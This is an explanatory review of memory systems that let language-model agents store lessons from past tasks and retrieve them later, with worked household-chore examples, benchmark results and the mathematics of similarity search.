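# Reusing stored lessons in language-model reasoning: retrieval, transfer and the persistence of errors

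## What a memory of lessons is and how a model uses it

A large language model produces text from its weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the text in its input. When a session ends, the input is gone and the weights are unchanged, so a model that needed thirty steps to work out a task today will start the same task from scratch tomorrow. A memory of lessons is one remedy. Software around the model saves notes on finished tasks and, when a new task arrives, copies the notes that look relevant into the input so that the model can use them in its reasoning.

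Most of the research concerns agents, meaning language models that issue a command to an environment, read the result and choose the next command. The method is practical for agents because it needs no access to the weights, so it also works with commercial models that users can reach only over the internet. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that researchers have to test by experiment whether the method improves results, because what an agent keeps affects both its next task and everything it later learns.

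### One household task from start to finish

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a household simulator that agents can play as a text game. The game describes a room, sets a chore such as "put a clean mug in cabinet", and responds to each typed command with a line of text. If a command does not work, the response is "Nothing happens". The mug run below is an invented example that uses the game's vocabulary.

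Suppose the agent has done other chores before, and its memory bank, the store it can draw on in later tasks, holds items from them. The first step is retrieval, the choice of which stored items to show the model. The software compares the new task with the old ones and takes the closest matches. In a real example from *UMEM* (2026), the task was to put a clean cloth on a countertop, and the system retrieved lessons from chores with a plate, a knife and a pan. The plate lesson, which would work just as well for a mug, lists the steps in order: locate the plate, pick it up, wash it at the sink basin, and carry it to the countertop.

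The next step, injection, places the retrieved items in the model's input. In *LifeMem* (2026), the ALFWorld prompt puts them after the permitted commands and worked examples, under a line that introduces them as skill documents from past experience. Wang and colleagues add an instruction to treat the text as guidance and adapt it to what the agent observes.

The agent then goes to countertop 1, sees a mug, takes it, goes to sinkbasin 1, washes the mug, goes to cabinet 1, opens the door and puts the mug inside. Real runs can involve much more searching. *State-OPD* (2026) reproduces a run in which the agent had to put a mug in the coffee machine. The agent went through six cabinets and didn't pick up a mug until its tenth turn.

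The outcome of an attempt has to be judged. In ALFWorld, the game signals success when a clean mug is in a cabinet, and the experimenters count the run as a failure if the agent uses up its allowed steps, which Wang and colleagues set at fifty. This result applies to the whole run and does not show which of the seven or eight actions mattered. The raw record of the attempt, with its actions, the game's replies and the outcome, is called a trajectory.

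Another call to a language model turns the trajectory into a lesson, a general statement inferred from one or more trajectories and kept for later use. In one of their prompts for drawing guidance from successful runs, Wang and colleagues ask the model to separate what transfers, such as the order of sub-goals, from what does not, such as particular objects and locations. For the mug, the lesson might be to find the object, wash it at the sink basin, carry it to the cabinet, and open the door if it is closed. The software adds the trajectory and the lesson to the memory bank before the next task begins.

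### The loop in notation

Wang and colleagues write this cycle in a form that, with the numbering of tasks left out, comes to four lines:

```
C  = R(task, M ∪ S, B)
e  ~ π(· | task, C)
M' = M ∪ {(task, e, y)}
S' = U(S, A; M')
```

In the first line, M is the store of trajectories, S is the store of lessons, and M ∪ S is the two together. R is the retrieval procedure. B is the retrieval budget, which caps how much R may return because a model's input has a finite length. In the experiments, the basic setting was five trajectories. The retrieved result, C, is the context, which is the text that the software injects.

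The second line describes the attempt. Here π is the model, and e is the sequence of actions and observations it produces given the task and C. The sign ~ means that e is a random draw, so the same model with the same context can act differently on a second try. The record stores e together with the outcome y, which is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The last two lines are the update. M' is the old store of trajectories plus the new trajectory. A is the set of candidate lessons that the model has distilled from the available records, and U is the rule for incorporating them into S. U may append them. It may also filter them, delete old entries or merge several into one, using M' as evidence. M' and S' then serve as M and S for the next task.

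Nothing in the four lines changes π, so any effect of experience has to pass through C. Researchers can isolate that effect by comparing against a no-memory baseline, in which the same model runs with the same tools on the same tasks but C is left empty. C also affects later lessons, because it influences e, e enters M', and later lessons come out of M'. A mistaken lesson can therefore shape the records from which the model infers new lessons, a process that Wang and colleagues call error reproduction.

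Some systems retrieve once, at the start of a task, and others at every step, according to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Another survey, *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), sorts systems by how far the stored item departs from the record of a run, into categories which it calls storage, reflection and experience. In storage, each entry corresponds to one run. Reflection adds a critique or correction of a run. Experience extracts rules from a batch of similar runs, and the rules have to be much shorter than the runs.

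### Origins

Most agents in this research build on *ReAct* (2022), a method in which the model alternates written reasoning with commands. In its published run for the task "put a clean knife in countertop", the agent first plans to find a knife, clean it and then put it down. The agent had no stored lessons, and a reminder to clean the knife before putting it down would have added nothing to this plan.

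In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a reflection after a failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. With at most three reflections in memory, it completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated trials. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent compiled a list of insights from training tasks, then had one attempt at each unseen task, with the whole list and its most similar past successes in the prompt. Voyager (Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, 2023), an agent for the game Minecraft, stored what it learned as executable programs in a skill library. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likens this library to a set of key-value pairs, with a skill's description as the key and its code as the value. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) did something similar for web browsing, extracting routines that recur across tasks. ReasoningBank,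 a later system, stores reasoning strategies drawn from successes and failures.

### The test environments

Six environments recur in experiments on stored lessons.

| Environment | What the agent does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | The right object, in the right state, in the right place |
| ScienceWorld | Elementary-science tasks in a text game | Completion of the set task |
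| WebShop | Shopping in a simulated online store from a written request | Purchase of a product that matches the request |
| WebArena | Errands on working replicas of websites, such as a shop or a forum | A correct answer or the correct final state of the site |
| AppWorld | Writing code to operate simulated everyday apps for a user | The correct final state of the apps, with no unwanted changes |
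| ARC-AGI (versions 1 and 2) | Inferring, from a few examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another | The exact output grid |

ALFWorld has six types of chore: placing one object, placing two, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before placing it. Shridhar and colleagues provide 3,553 training games and a test set of 134 in rooms absent from training. Other test sets are often small. Wang and colleagues evaluated on those 134 games, 100 WebShop requests and 60 ScienceWorld tasks. In a single run, one task changes the success rate by 0.7 percentage points on ALFWorld, 1 on WebShop and 1.7 on ScienceWorld. A two-point difference on ScienceWorld is therefore weak evidence unless it persists over repeated runs.

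### Documents, preferences and trained weights

Using stored lessons resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of texts and gives the model the relevant passages. The two share much of the same machinery but differ in where the text comes from. A lesson is a conclusion that a model drew from an agent's attempt at something, while a document such as an encyclopedia article exists before the agent starts work and does not change with what the agent does. Hu and colleagues concede that this distinction has blurred. Some researchers test what they describe as agent memory on document question-answering, and some retrieval systems now refine their own store as they run.

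A chatbot that remembers its user's dietary restrictions is storing facts, not lessons. Hu and colleagues separate factual memory, which records knowledge about users and surroundings, from experiential memory, which improves an agent's ability to solve problems. *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces what one of its comparison systems retrieved for the ALFWorld task "put a mug in sidetable". The list included dated entries on a CD moved to a shelf, a phone moved to a bed and a tissue box taken from a desk. The agent completed the task in 16 steps, but those entries contained no advice on how to do it.

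Training differs from both because it changes π. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can teach an agent the same household routine. But Zhao and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation, requires access to the weights and risks making the model worse at other things.

The word "memory" also covers some of these trained forms. Hu and colleagues distinguish token-level memory, made of separate units that people can inspect and edit outside the model, from parametric memory in the weights and latent memory in the model's internal vectors. ExpeL's list of insights is an external text memory, so anyone can read it and correct or delete a line. The agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained on ALFWorld has its memory in its weights. Over 50,000 training episodes it learned habits such as searching all the drawers in a kitchen for a knife, but nobody can delete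 one of these habits as they could a sentence. MemoryLLM, which Liang and colleagues describe, keeps a fixed-size pool of memory in the model's internal vector space, which people also can't read directly. External text is the most common form and has the largest literature.

### Why reusing a conclusion differs from reusing a fact

A record such as "In that run, mug 3 was in cabinet 6" remains true of that run, though it may be useless in another kitchen, whereas a lesson such as "To put a mug away, take it straight to the cabinet" is a claim about tasks the agent has not yet seen. Suppose the agent inferred this lesson from a successful run at "put a mug in cabinet". The run succeeded partly because the task did not require a clean mug, a condition the lesson omits. The task "put a clean mug in cabinet" differs by one word, so a search by similarity could easily return the lesson, and an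 agent that followed it would fail. It would fail even if it found a mug already in a cabinet, because it would still have to clean that mug at the sink and put it back.

A successful run also shows only that a certain series of actions was enough in a certain room. It does not show which of those actions the task required, because the agent never tried leaving one out. The plate lesson in UMEM includes a warning that skipping the cleaning step leads to failure. A success cannot by itself justify that warning, though the wording of the task or a failed attempt could. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to compression, since shortening a long record into a rule requires deciding which details matter and under what conditions the pattern holds, and the next task may lack a condition that the rule depended on but did not state.

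In a worked case from *MemHarness* (2026), an agent had to cool a cup and put it on a side table. Retrieval returned a lesson from a task about placing two credit cards on a coffee table, which advised going directly to the final destination once the agent has "acquired and prepared" the object. Credit cards need no preparation, but the cup had to be cooled in the fridge before the advice applied. The agent had already done this, and MemHarness rewrote the lesson to spell out the condition before the agent relied on it. If the cup had still been warm, an agent that took "prepared" for granted could have gone to the side table too soon.

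Even when a lesson is worded more generally, the agent must judge when it applies. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) quotes a stored item that covers cooling, heating and cleaning together: find the object, pick it up, change its state at the correct appliance, then move it to its destination. This item applies to many more tasks than a lesson about plates, but the agent still has to recognise which kind of task it faces. Another entry in the same memory states that opening a closed destination early can simplify the rest of the task, but does not specify when.

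A lesson may depend on conditions so ordinary that no one would think to record them, such as the wording of a command. In the 2020 version of ALFWorld, the command for setting an object down is "put", but LifeMem's prompt requires "move" and forbids any other form. A lesson that quotes "put" is correct for the game in which the agent learned it, but an agent that copied it under LifeMem's rules would issue an invalid command whenever it tried to set an object down.

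## Writing a lesson after a task

When a run ends, the model that writes the lesson has the trajectory and usually a label of success or failure. It has to leave out most of the run, because a lesson that kept every detail would apply only to the kitchen or web page where the run took place. Designers of memory systems disagree about how much to leave out, whether failed runs should also produce lessons, and who decides that a run failed.

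### One run in four forms

Take the invented mug run again, and suppose that the agent looked in a drawer before it found the mug. The raw record, slightly shortened, would be:

```
Task: put a clean mug in cabinet
1  go to drawer 1                  drawer 1 is closed
2  open drawer 1                   a spoon
3  go to countertop 1              a mug and a knife
4  take mug 1 from countertop 1    done
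5  go to sinkbasin 1               nothing there
6  clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1    done
7  go to cabinet 1                 cabinet 1 is closed
8  open cabinet 1                  empty
9  put mug 1 in/on cabinet 1       done
Outcome: success
```

A workflow keeps the order of the useful actions and puts variables where the particular objects were:

```
To put a clean {object} in a {container}:
   go to {place of object}, take {object}
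   go to {sink}, clean {object} with {sink}
   go to {container}, open {container}, put {object} in {container}
```

A rule is a sentence of advice, such as "If the task asks for an object in a certain state, change its state before taking it to its destination." An abstract concept describes a reusable part that the model can combine with others:

```
Name:        prepare, then deliver
Parameters:  an object, a destination, and a preparation
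             (any routine that changes the object)
Use when:    the task names both a state and a place
Result:      the object, in that state, at that place
```

| Form | What it drops | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Nothing that happened | Which of the nine actions to copy |
| Workflow | The drawer, the mug's location, what the agent saw | Where the object is, and whether the container needs opening |
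| Rule | Also the commands and the sink | How to bring about the required state |
| Abstract concept | Also any particular kind of preparation | Which preparation the task needs, and every command for it |

The general forms also go beyond the evidence from the run. The rule and the concept cover both washing a mug and heating an egg, but the run contains evidence only about washing one mug. Even the workflow goes beyond it, since it includes "open {container}" only because this cabinet happened to be closed.

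### How general to be

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) stored lessons as workflows. They gave a model web tasks with the actions that had solved them, and asked it for sequences of at least two actions that recur across tasks. Each sequence was supposed to cover only part of a task. For example, from a request to buy dry cat food and have it delivered, the model should extract the steps for finding a product, with "{product-name}" in place of the cat food. The model did not always remove such details. One published workflow, for opening a forum, contains the command `click('42')`, which works only while the "Forums" link has that number on the page.

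With these workflows, GPT-4 completed 35.5 per cent of WebArena's 812 tasks. The best earlier agent without human-written knowledge of the sites had completed 23.5 per cent, but it read the pages in a different format, so memory was not the only difference.

It is less clear that the gain came from generalising. In a cruder version, software kept whole successful runs, dropped duplicates and deleted malformed commands. This did as well as the model-written workflows on WebArena, at 35.6 per cent, although the agent needed slightly more steps (6.3 on average against 5.9). On Mind2Web, a benchmark that scores each action an agent predicts in a web task, the agent got 45.1 per cent of steps right with the model-written workflows and 43.4 per cent with the cruder version.

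Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL with only its list of insights and then with only its past successes, using GPT-3.5 as the agent. On HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, it succeeded 36 per cent of the time with the insights and 31 per cent with the past successes. On ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, the past successes worked better, at 55 per cent against 50, and on WebShop there was almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that household chores depend on specific sequences of actions, which a full example supplies, while question-answering benefits more from general guidelines. The agent did best with both, reaching 39 per cent on HotpotQA and 59 per cent on ALFWorld.

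A fixed routine can also fail because the agent can't react while it runs. Wang, Mao and colleagues turned each workflow into a single command that runs all its steps. When someone types "New York" into a flight-booking site, the site often offers a list of nearby airports, and a command with a fixed order of steps can't choose from a list that appears halfway through. The agents called these commands in only 18.5 per cent of tasks.

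In *ArcMemo*, Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) tested hints at five levels of specificity, though on only ten ARC-AGI puzzles. The model solved four puzzles with the most specific hints and generally fewer as the hints became vaguer. In the researchers' view, a detailed hint is more useful for solving a puzzle but harder to match to a new one.

### Whether to learn from failures

Agent Workflow Memory writes workflows only from successful runs. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) objects that this design cannot learn from failures, recoveries after a mistake, or runs that succeeded inefficiently. Ho and colleagues also leave out failed attempts, reasoning that patterns from a flawed attempt would carry its mistakes forward. They accept that failed attempts probably contain useful information, but regard finding the error in them as an open problem.

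ExpeL learns from failures by comparing them with successes. During training the agent retries each task it fails, so for many tasks the store holds both a failed run and a successful one. Zhao and colleagues show a model such a pair and ask what went wrong. They also show it lists of successes from different tasks and ask what good practices they share. Each time, the model sees the current list of insights and can add one, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new insight starts with a score of two. An edit or an upvote raises the score by one, a downvote lowers it by one, and the software deletes the insight if its score reaches zero. The votes are a safeguard, since even a successful run can be a poor example to follow.

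Adding more material about failures did not always help. When Zhao and colleagues added the agent's written reflections on its failures to the pairs and lists, success on HotpotQA fell from 39 to 29 per cent, barely above the 28 per cent of an agent with no lessons. They suspect that some of the reflections contained invented explanations, which misled the model that wrote the insights.

### ReasoningBank step by step

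Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a system that writes pieces of strategy in plain language from successes and failures alike. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description, and a content field with the advice itself. In this format, an item from the mug run might be:

```
Title:        Prepare before delivering
Description:  Bring an object into the required state before
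              taking it to its destination.
Content:      Check whether the task names a state, such as clean
              or hot. If it does, find the object, take it to the
              appliance that produces that state, and confirm the
              change before going to the destination.
```

The bank starts empty and the tasks arrive one at a time. For each task, the software finds the most similar earlier task and adds the items stored from that task to the agent's instructions. The agent then has up to 30 steps to complete the new task.

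Next the same model judges the run, using a different prompt and without seeing the correct answer. It reads the user's request, the agent's actions, the final state of the page and the agent's reply, then writes its reasoning and ends with "success" or "failure". The prompt includes warnings about particular mistakes. For example, if the user asked for the most-searched items in a shop and the agent never sorted the items by number of searches, the run has probably failed.

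The model receives one of two prompts for writing the lesson, depending on the label. After a success, it is told to explain why the run worked and which strategies would transfer. After a failure, it is told to identify the causes and ways to prevent them. In one published case, an agent failed on a shopping site because its imprecise search terms returned a long list of irrelevant products. The resulting items were to use better search terms and the site's filters. Both prompts limit the model to three items per run, which should apply beyond the particular website.

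Finally, the software appends the new items to the bank, along with the request and the trajectory, without merging, rewriting or deleting anything. Ouyang and colleagues kept this step simple so that any improvement would come from the content of the items. They describe one strategy, for finding information about a user, as evolving from following links to cross-checking the requirements of the task. Because the software never rewrites an item, this change must have happened across separate items.

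The judge is the weakest part of the process. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring 72.7 per cent of the time. More than a quarter of the runs therefore went to the wrong prompt, which asked the model to explain why a failed run had succeeded or why a successful one had failed. To test how much this matters, Ouyang and colleagues randomly flipped a chosen share of the correct labels. Success rates were similar when 70 to 90 per cent of the labels were correct, and highest when all of them were. But random flips are a mild kind of error, and a real judge's mistakes may not be random. A model that misreads a page while acting may misread it again while judging, and it may grade its own work too generously.

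ALFWorld and ARC-AGI do not need such a judge, because the ALFWorld game signals success and software can test a proposed rule on an ARC-AGI puzzle's solved examples.

### ReasoningBank's results

Ouyang and colleagues ran the system on 684 WebArena tasks with three models from 2025. They left out the map tasks because of problems with the map website. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. "Full trajectories" refers to Synapse, an earlier method that shows the agent past runs as examples, and "workflows" refers to Agent Workflow Memory.

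| Model | No memory | Full trajectories | Workflows | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

By the developers' own figures, the gains over the no-memory baseline come to about 57, 49 and 31 extra tasks.

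With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Agent Workflow Memory completed about six fewer tasks than the baseline. That difference could be chance, but the agent also took more steps, 8.9 on average instead of 8.0. Ouyang and colleagues gave all the memory systems the same retrieval and storage, so that only the form of the lesson differed. This makes the comparison fairer, but they therefore did not test Agent Workflow Memory as designed, with all the workflows for a website in the agent's input. They left it out of their software repair tests because an agent that can type any command rarely repeats a fixed routine. On those tests, which used 500 real software issues, ReasoningBank raised the share resolved from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

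ReasoningBank also shortened the runs. The average number of steps on WebArena fell from 9.7 to 8.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 8.8 to 7.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 8.0 to 7.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reduction was larger in successful runs than in failed ones. On the shopping tasks, for example, successful runs fell from 6.8 steps to 4.7 and failed runs from 8.7 to 7.3. Ouyang and colleagues infer that the items help the agent find a solution sooner. However, the successful runs with and without ReasoningBank do not cover the same tasks, so part of the difference may come from which tasks the agent solved.

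Judging and writing took about 3,700 of the roughly 53,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) used in an average task, far fewer than acting took. The total was 4.3 per cent higher than without memory.

The last column of the table comes from an extension in which the agent attempts each task five times. The model compares the five trajectories, looks for what the successful ones share and where the others went wrong, and writes at most five items from the whole set. The scores are for one attempt picked at random from the five, so they reflect better lessons and not just more chances to succeed. The extra gain is two to three points, but acting takes roughly five times as much compute.

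Ouyang and colleagues separated these effects on the 187 shopping tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash choosing the best of its five attempts at each. The model completed 42.2 per cent of the tasks without memory and 52.4 per cent when it wrote lessons from each attempt separately. Comparing the attempts before writing lessons raised this to 55.1 per cent, or about five more tasks.

On the same shopping tasks, with one attempt each, ReasoningBank completed 46.5 per cent with lessons from successes alone and 49.7 per cent with lessons from successes and failures, a difference of six tasks. Adding failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent. This is some evidence that failed runs need a separate prompt, since a model prompted to extract useful routines from a failed run may save the routine that failed.

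### ArcMemo's concepts

ARC-AGI puzzles combine a limited stock of ideas in new ways, which makes them a hard test for lessons that describe a whole solution. In an example from Ho and colleagues, one solved puzzle has the rule "if A and B, then C", another has "if D, then E", and a new puzzle needs "if B, then E". A lesson that stores the first rule whole ties B to A and C, so the model has to separate B from them before using it. If A, B, C, D and E are stored as separate entries, the model only has to pick B and E and join them.

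Ho and colleagues tried two formats for lessons. In the simpler one, an entry has a situation and a suggestion, and the rest is left to the model. Its entries were occasionally too specific; one combined counting, drawing columns and sorting. The stricter format uses ideas from programming. Each entry has a title, a description, cues for when it is relevant, parameters and the kind of result it produces. A parameter can itself be a procedure, so one entry for sorting objects can cover sorting by size, colour or any other measure. To keep the model from recording trivial details of the code, they first had it turn each solution into a rough outline. They also gave it a short version of the existing entries so that it could extend one instead of writing a near-duplicate.

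OpenAI's o4-mini was given two attempts at each of 100 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. It scored 55.17 per cent without memory and 59.33 per cent with the stricter format. Ho and colleagues report this as a 7.5 per cent relative gain, which amounts to about four puzzles. The baseline score varied by around three points between samples. The simpler format reached 56.67 per cent, and a single running summary of past experience, modelled on an earlier system called Dynamic Cheatsheet, reached 57.67 per cent.

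When the model could also retry after seeing its program fail on the examples, most of the advantage of memory disappeared. After one retry, the scores were 66.67 per cent without memory and 67.33 with it; after two, 69.00 and 70.83. Ho and colleagues think a model with more attempts rediscovers what the entries contain.

For the main experiment, Ho and colleagues filled the memory with concepts taken from solutions that people had written for 160 other puzzles, and then left it unchanged, so the model had not learned these concepts from its own attempts either. A separate experiment, using the simpler format, added the model's own solutions as it worked. This made almost no difference before any retries (56.00 per cent with the additions, 56.67 without) and brought a small gain after two retries (70.00 against 67.67).

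Models have since come close to solving ARC-AGI-1 without any such memory. The ARC Prize Foundation's "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5 per cent. In the official test, models produce the finished grid, whereas Ho and colleagues had o4-mini write a program, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, the gain from newer models is about ten times the gain from adding memory to o4-mini.

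### One label for many actions

All of these methods start from one label for the whole run, so the model that writes the lesson has to guess which actions affected the outcome. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Most work on it comes from reinforcement learning, which has the same difficulty but uses the label to update a model's weights instead of to write a lesson.

Judging each action by the outcome of the whole run leads to errors in both directions. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how training can reinforce useless actions because they occurred in a successful run, and suppress useful ones because the run later failed. *TRIAGE* (2026) adds that a successful run can contain a harmful action from which the agent recovered. For example, an agent might put a dirty mug in the cabinet, notice the mistake, take the mug out and wash it, and the run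 would still be labeled a success.

In a simulator, researchers can replace some of the guessing with a test. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, remove a step from a successful run and replay the rest. They count step t as redundant if

```
V( τ \ ({t} ∪ D(t)) ) = 1
```

Here τ is the trajectory, and D(t) is the set of later steps that become impossible without step t. The backslash means "with these steps removed", and V is 1 if the task still succeeds. In the mug run, the agent cannot open drawer 1 without going to it, so removing step 1 also removes step 2. The agent can still put a clean mug in the cabinet using the other seven steps, so steps 1 and 2 are redundant. Without step 6, the mug would be dirty and the run would fail.

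A failed replay is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out clothes. If they remove only the return, the run fails because the agent is still in the bathroom, even though the whole detour was unnecessary.

Replay also relies on hindsight. It shows that the agent did not need to open the drawer in the mug run, but the agent did not know where the mug was, and looking in the drawer ruled out one place. A lesson to skip drawers would be wrong in a kitchen where the mugs are in a drawer. A related problem is that removing an action that only gathers information, such as examining an object, never changes the outcome of a replay, so Wen and colleagues treat all such actions as necessary by default. The method also needs an environment that researchers can reset and run again, which a live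 website usually does not allow.

Failed runs are harder still, because there is no working version to examine. *My FAULT* (2026) presents a training method in which a model diagnoses its own failures, much as a model does when given ReasoningBank's failure prompt, and spreads the penalty over the steps. In 82 of 300 failed runs, the step with the largest penalty was the one that an independent model had marked as decisive. That is better than chance, but the two disagreed on most runs, and the independent model could also be wrong. The first error may also come late. *InT* (2026) examined wrong solutions to reasoning problems, and over 60 per cent of first errors came after the fiftieth step.

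Comparing two attempts at the same task, as ExpeL does, narrows the possible explanations for the outcome. If the model washed the mug in the successful run but not in the failed one, washing is the obvious explanation. But two runs by a language model usually differ in more than one way. If the model also used a different cabinet in the failed run, the success and failure labels alone would fit a lesson about cabinets just as well, and the model has to rely on the wording of the task to choose between the two lessons.

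## Finding a stored lesson and giving it to the model

Most systems find stored lessons by looking for items whose wording resembles the new task. This search is quick even with thousands of items, but tasks with similar wording can require different procedures, as in the earlier example of the plain mug and the clean mug.

### Similarity search

Each stored item has a key, the text that the software compares with the new task. The key is often the description of the task that produced the item. An embedding model, which is a neural network trained to give related texts similar lists of numbers, turns each key into such a list, or vector. When a task arrives, the embedding model turns its description into a vector too, and the software scores every stored key against it. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

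```
cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)
```

To get a · b, the software multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the top k means retrieving the k items with the highest scores.

Real vectors often have a thousand entries or more. The vectors in the invented example below have seven, one for each of the words "put", "clean", "hot", "mug", "plate", "cabinet" and "countertop". An entry is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 otherwise.

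| Text | Vector | Cosine with the new task |
|---|---|---|
| New task: put a clean mug in cabinet | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | |
| Stored: put a mug in cabinet | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.87 |
| Stored: put a hot mug in cabinet | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.75 |
| Stored: put a clean plate on countertop | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.50 |

For the first stored task, the products add up to 3 and the lengths are 2 and √3, so the cosine is 3 / (2 × 1.73), or 0.87. With k = 1, the agent gets only the plain-mug procedure, which leaves out the washing. With k = 2 it also gets the procedure for heating a mug, and only with k = 3 does it get the washing step. A trained embedding model would produce different numbers and might rank the plate task higher, but its score would still measure how similar the texts are, not whether the procedure is complete.

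One way to improve the match is to search a description of when each lesson applies. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ReMe in which a model writes a "when to use" note for each lesson, and the software searches these notes. One note covers a user who wants to order a stock without naming a price, and its lesson is to look up the current price before placing the order. In a published case, an agent without this lesson made up a price, while an agent with it looked up the real one.

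Cao and colleagues compared their notes with other keys and found that the choice of key mattered little on 150 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent carries out requests by calling software functions. With Qwen3-14B as the agent, the success rate was 51.9 per cent with the notes as keys and 50.1 per cent with the original task descriptions, a difference of fewer than three tasks. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the rates were 56.1 and 56.2 per cent.

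### How many items to retrieve

Cao and colleagues also varied the number of retrieved lessons from 0 to 10. Success rose with the first few lessons and then levelled off, and retrieving more could lower it. They attributed the decline to a greater chance of including unhelpful lessons, and chose to retrieve five.

The best number of items to retrieve, k, also depends on how long the items are. In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) gave the model Seed-OSS-36B either raw records of successful attempts or lessons distilled from past attempts. As they raised k, performance with raw records could fall once the input became very long, but it held up better with lessons. For the same k, lessons did better than raw records on web shopping and software repair, where the records contain a lot of irrelevant output from the environment.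 Raw records did slightly better on mathematics, where a record is a worked solution.

Another problem with a larger k is redundancy, since the items closest to the task are often close to one another. Shen and colleagues score a retrieved set by its relevance and its diversity:

```
Q = (average similarity of the items to the task)
    − λ × (average similarity of the items to each other)
```

In the mug example, the top two items are the plain mug and the hot mug. Their average similarity to the task is 0.81 and their similarity to each other is 0.87, so with λ = 0.6, Q is 0.29. Replacing the hot mug with the clean plate lowers the average similarity to the task to 0.68 and the similarity between the items to 0.29, so Q rises to 0.51. A system that chose the pair with the highest Q would therefore retrieve the washing step with only two items.

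Shen and colleagues used Q to analyse results rather than to select items. Across their test problems, the correlation between Q and the improvement from memory was 0.25, which accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. The correlation was strongest with λ near 0.6. They found clearer evidence against relying on similarity alone when they thinned the memory bank by keeping one representative from each cluster of similar entries. The retrieved lessons became less similar to the task, but the agent did better with banks of intermediate size than with the full bank.

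### Hierarchies and reranking

Shen and colleagues arranged lessons in a tree to retrieve a more varied set without deleting any. A model writes a short description of the topic, problem and technique behind each lesson, and a clustering algorithm groups the descriptions into broad topics and then into narrower ones. For WebShop, 1,135 records formed 8 topics and 44 narrower groups. The software pools the lessons from the groups closest to the new task, and the model chooses the most useful ones.

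This agent performed better than one that took the top k lessons from an unstructured list, and its lessons came from more groups. But the simpler agent also had no model choosing among candidates, so the improvement may come from that choice as much as from the tree.

Choosing among candidates in this way is an example of reranking. Cosine similarity compares two vectors that the embedding model computed separately, whereas a language model can process the task and a candidate together and detect that the candidate lacks a washing step. Reranking every item in a large bank would take a lot of computation, so the software usually reranks only a short list.

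In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) measured reranking on a benchmark of 99 software bugs and 300 records of earlier fixes, with one record marked as related to each bug. In their best version, cosine similarity ranked the marked record first for 62.6 per cent of the bugs, and reranking the top five raised this to 68.7 per cent. With differently structured records, reranking raised the figure only from 65.7 to 66.7 per cent. For about a fifth of the bugs, the marked record was not in the top five, so reranking could not recover it.

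ReMe can rerank its five lessons and also rewrite them as a single piece of advice for the task. Cao and colleagues tested both steps on BFCL-V3 using Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning turned off. The agent completed 24.4 per cent of tasks without memory and 27.2 per cent with plain retrieval. Reranking raised this to 28.9 per cent, rewriting to 28.7, and both together to 29.0. Over four attempts, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 34.7 per cent with plain retrieval to 40.7 with both steps, a gain of about nine tasks.

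### Adapting a lesson to the current state

Rewriting at the start of a task is limited because the agent has seen only the request. *ADAMEM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent consult its memory at any step. It stores only successful runs and makes a key for each step from the history up to that point. An agent holding a dirty mug can then find moments when an earlier agent held a dirty plate, and the actions that followed.

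At each step, the agent proposes an action and decides whether to consult the memory. If it does, the software retrieves similar moments, and the model writes a short strategy for its current situation and chooses an action again. The software discards the strategy after one step in the "high" setting, while in the "low" setting the agent keeps it until it asks for a new one. Keeping the strategy takes fewer tokens, but it may no longer fit the situation.

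Zhang and colleagues report relative gains of up to 13 per cent on ALFWorld and 11 per cent on WebShop over systems with fixed guidance. If a system with fixed guidance completed 60 per cent of tasks, a 13 per cent relative gain would add just under eight percentage points.

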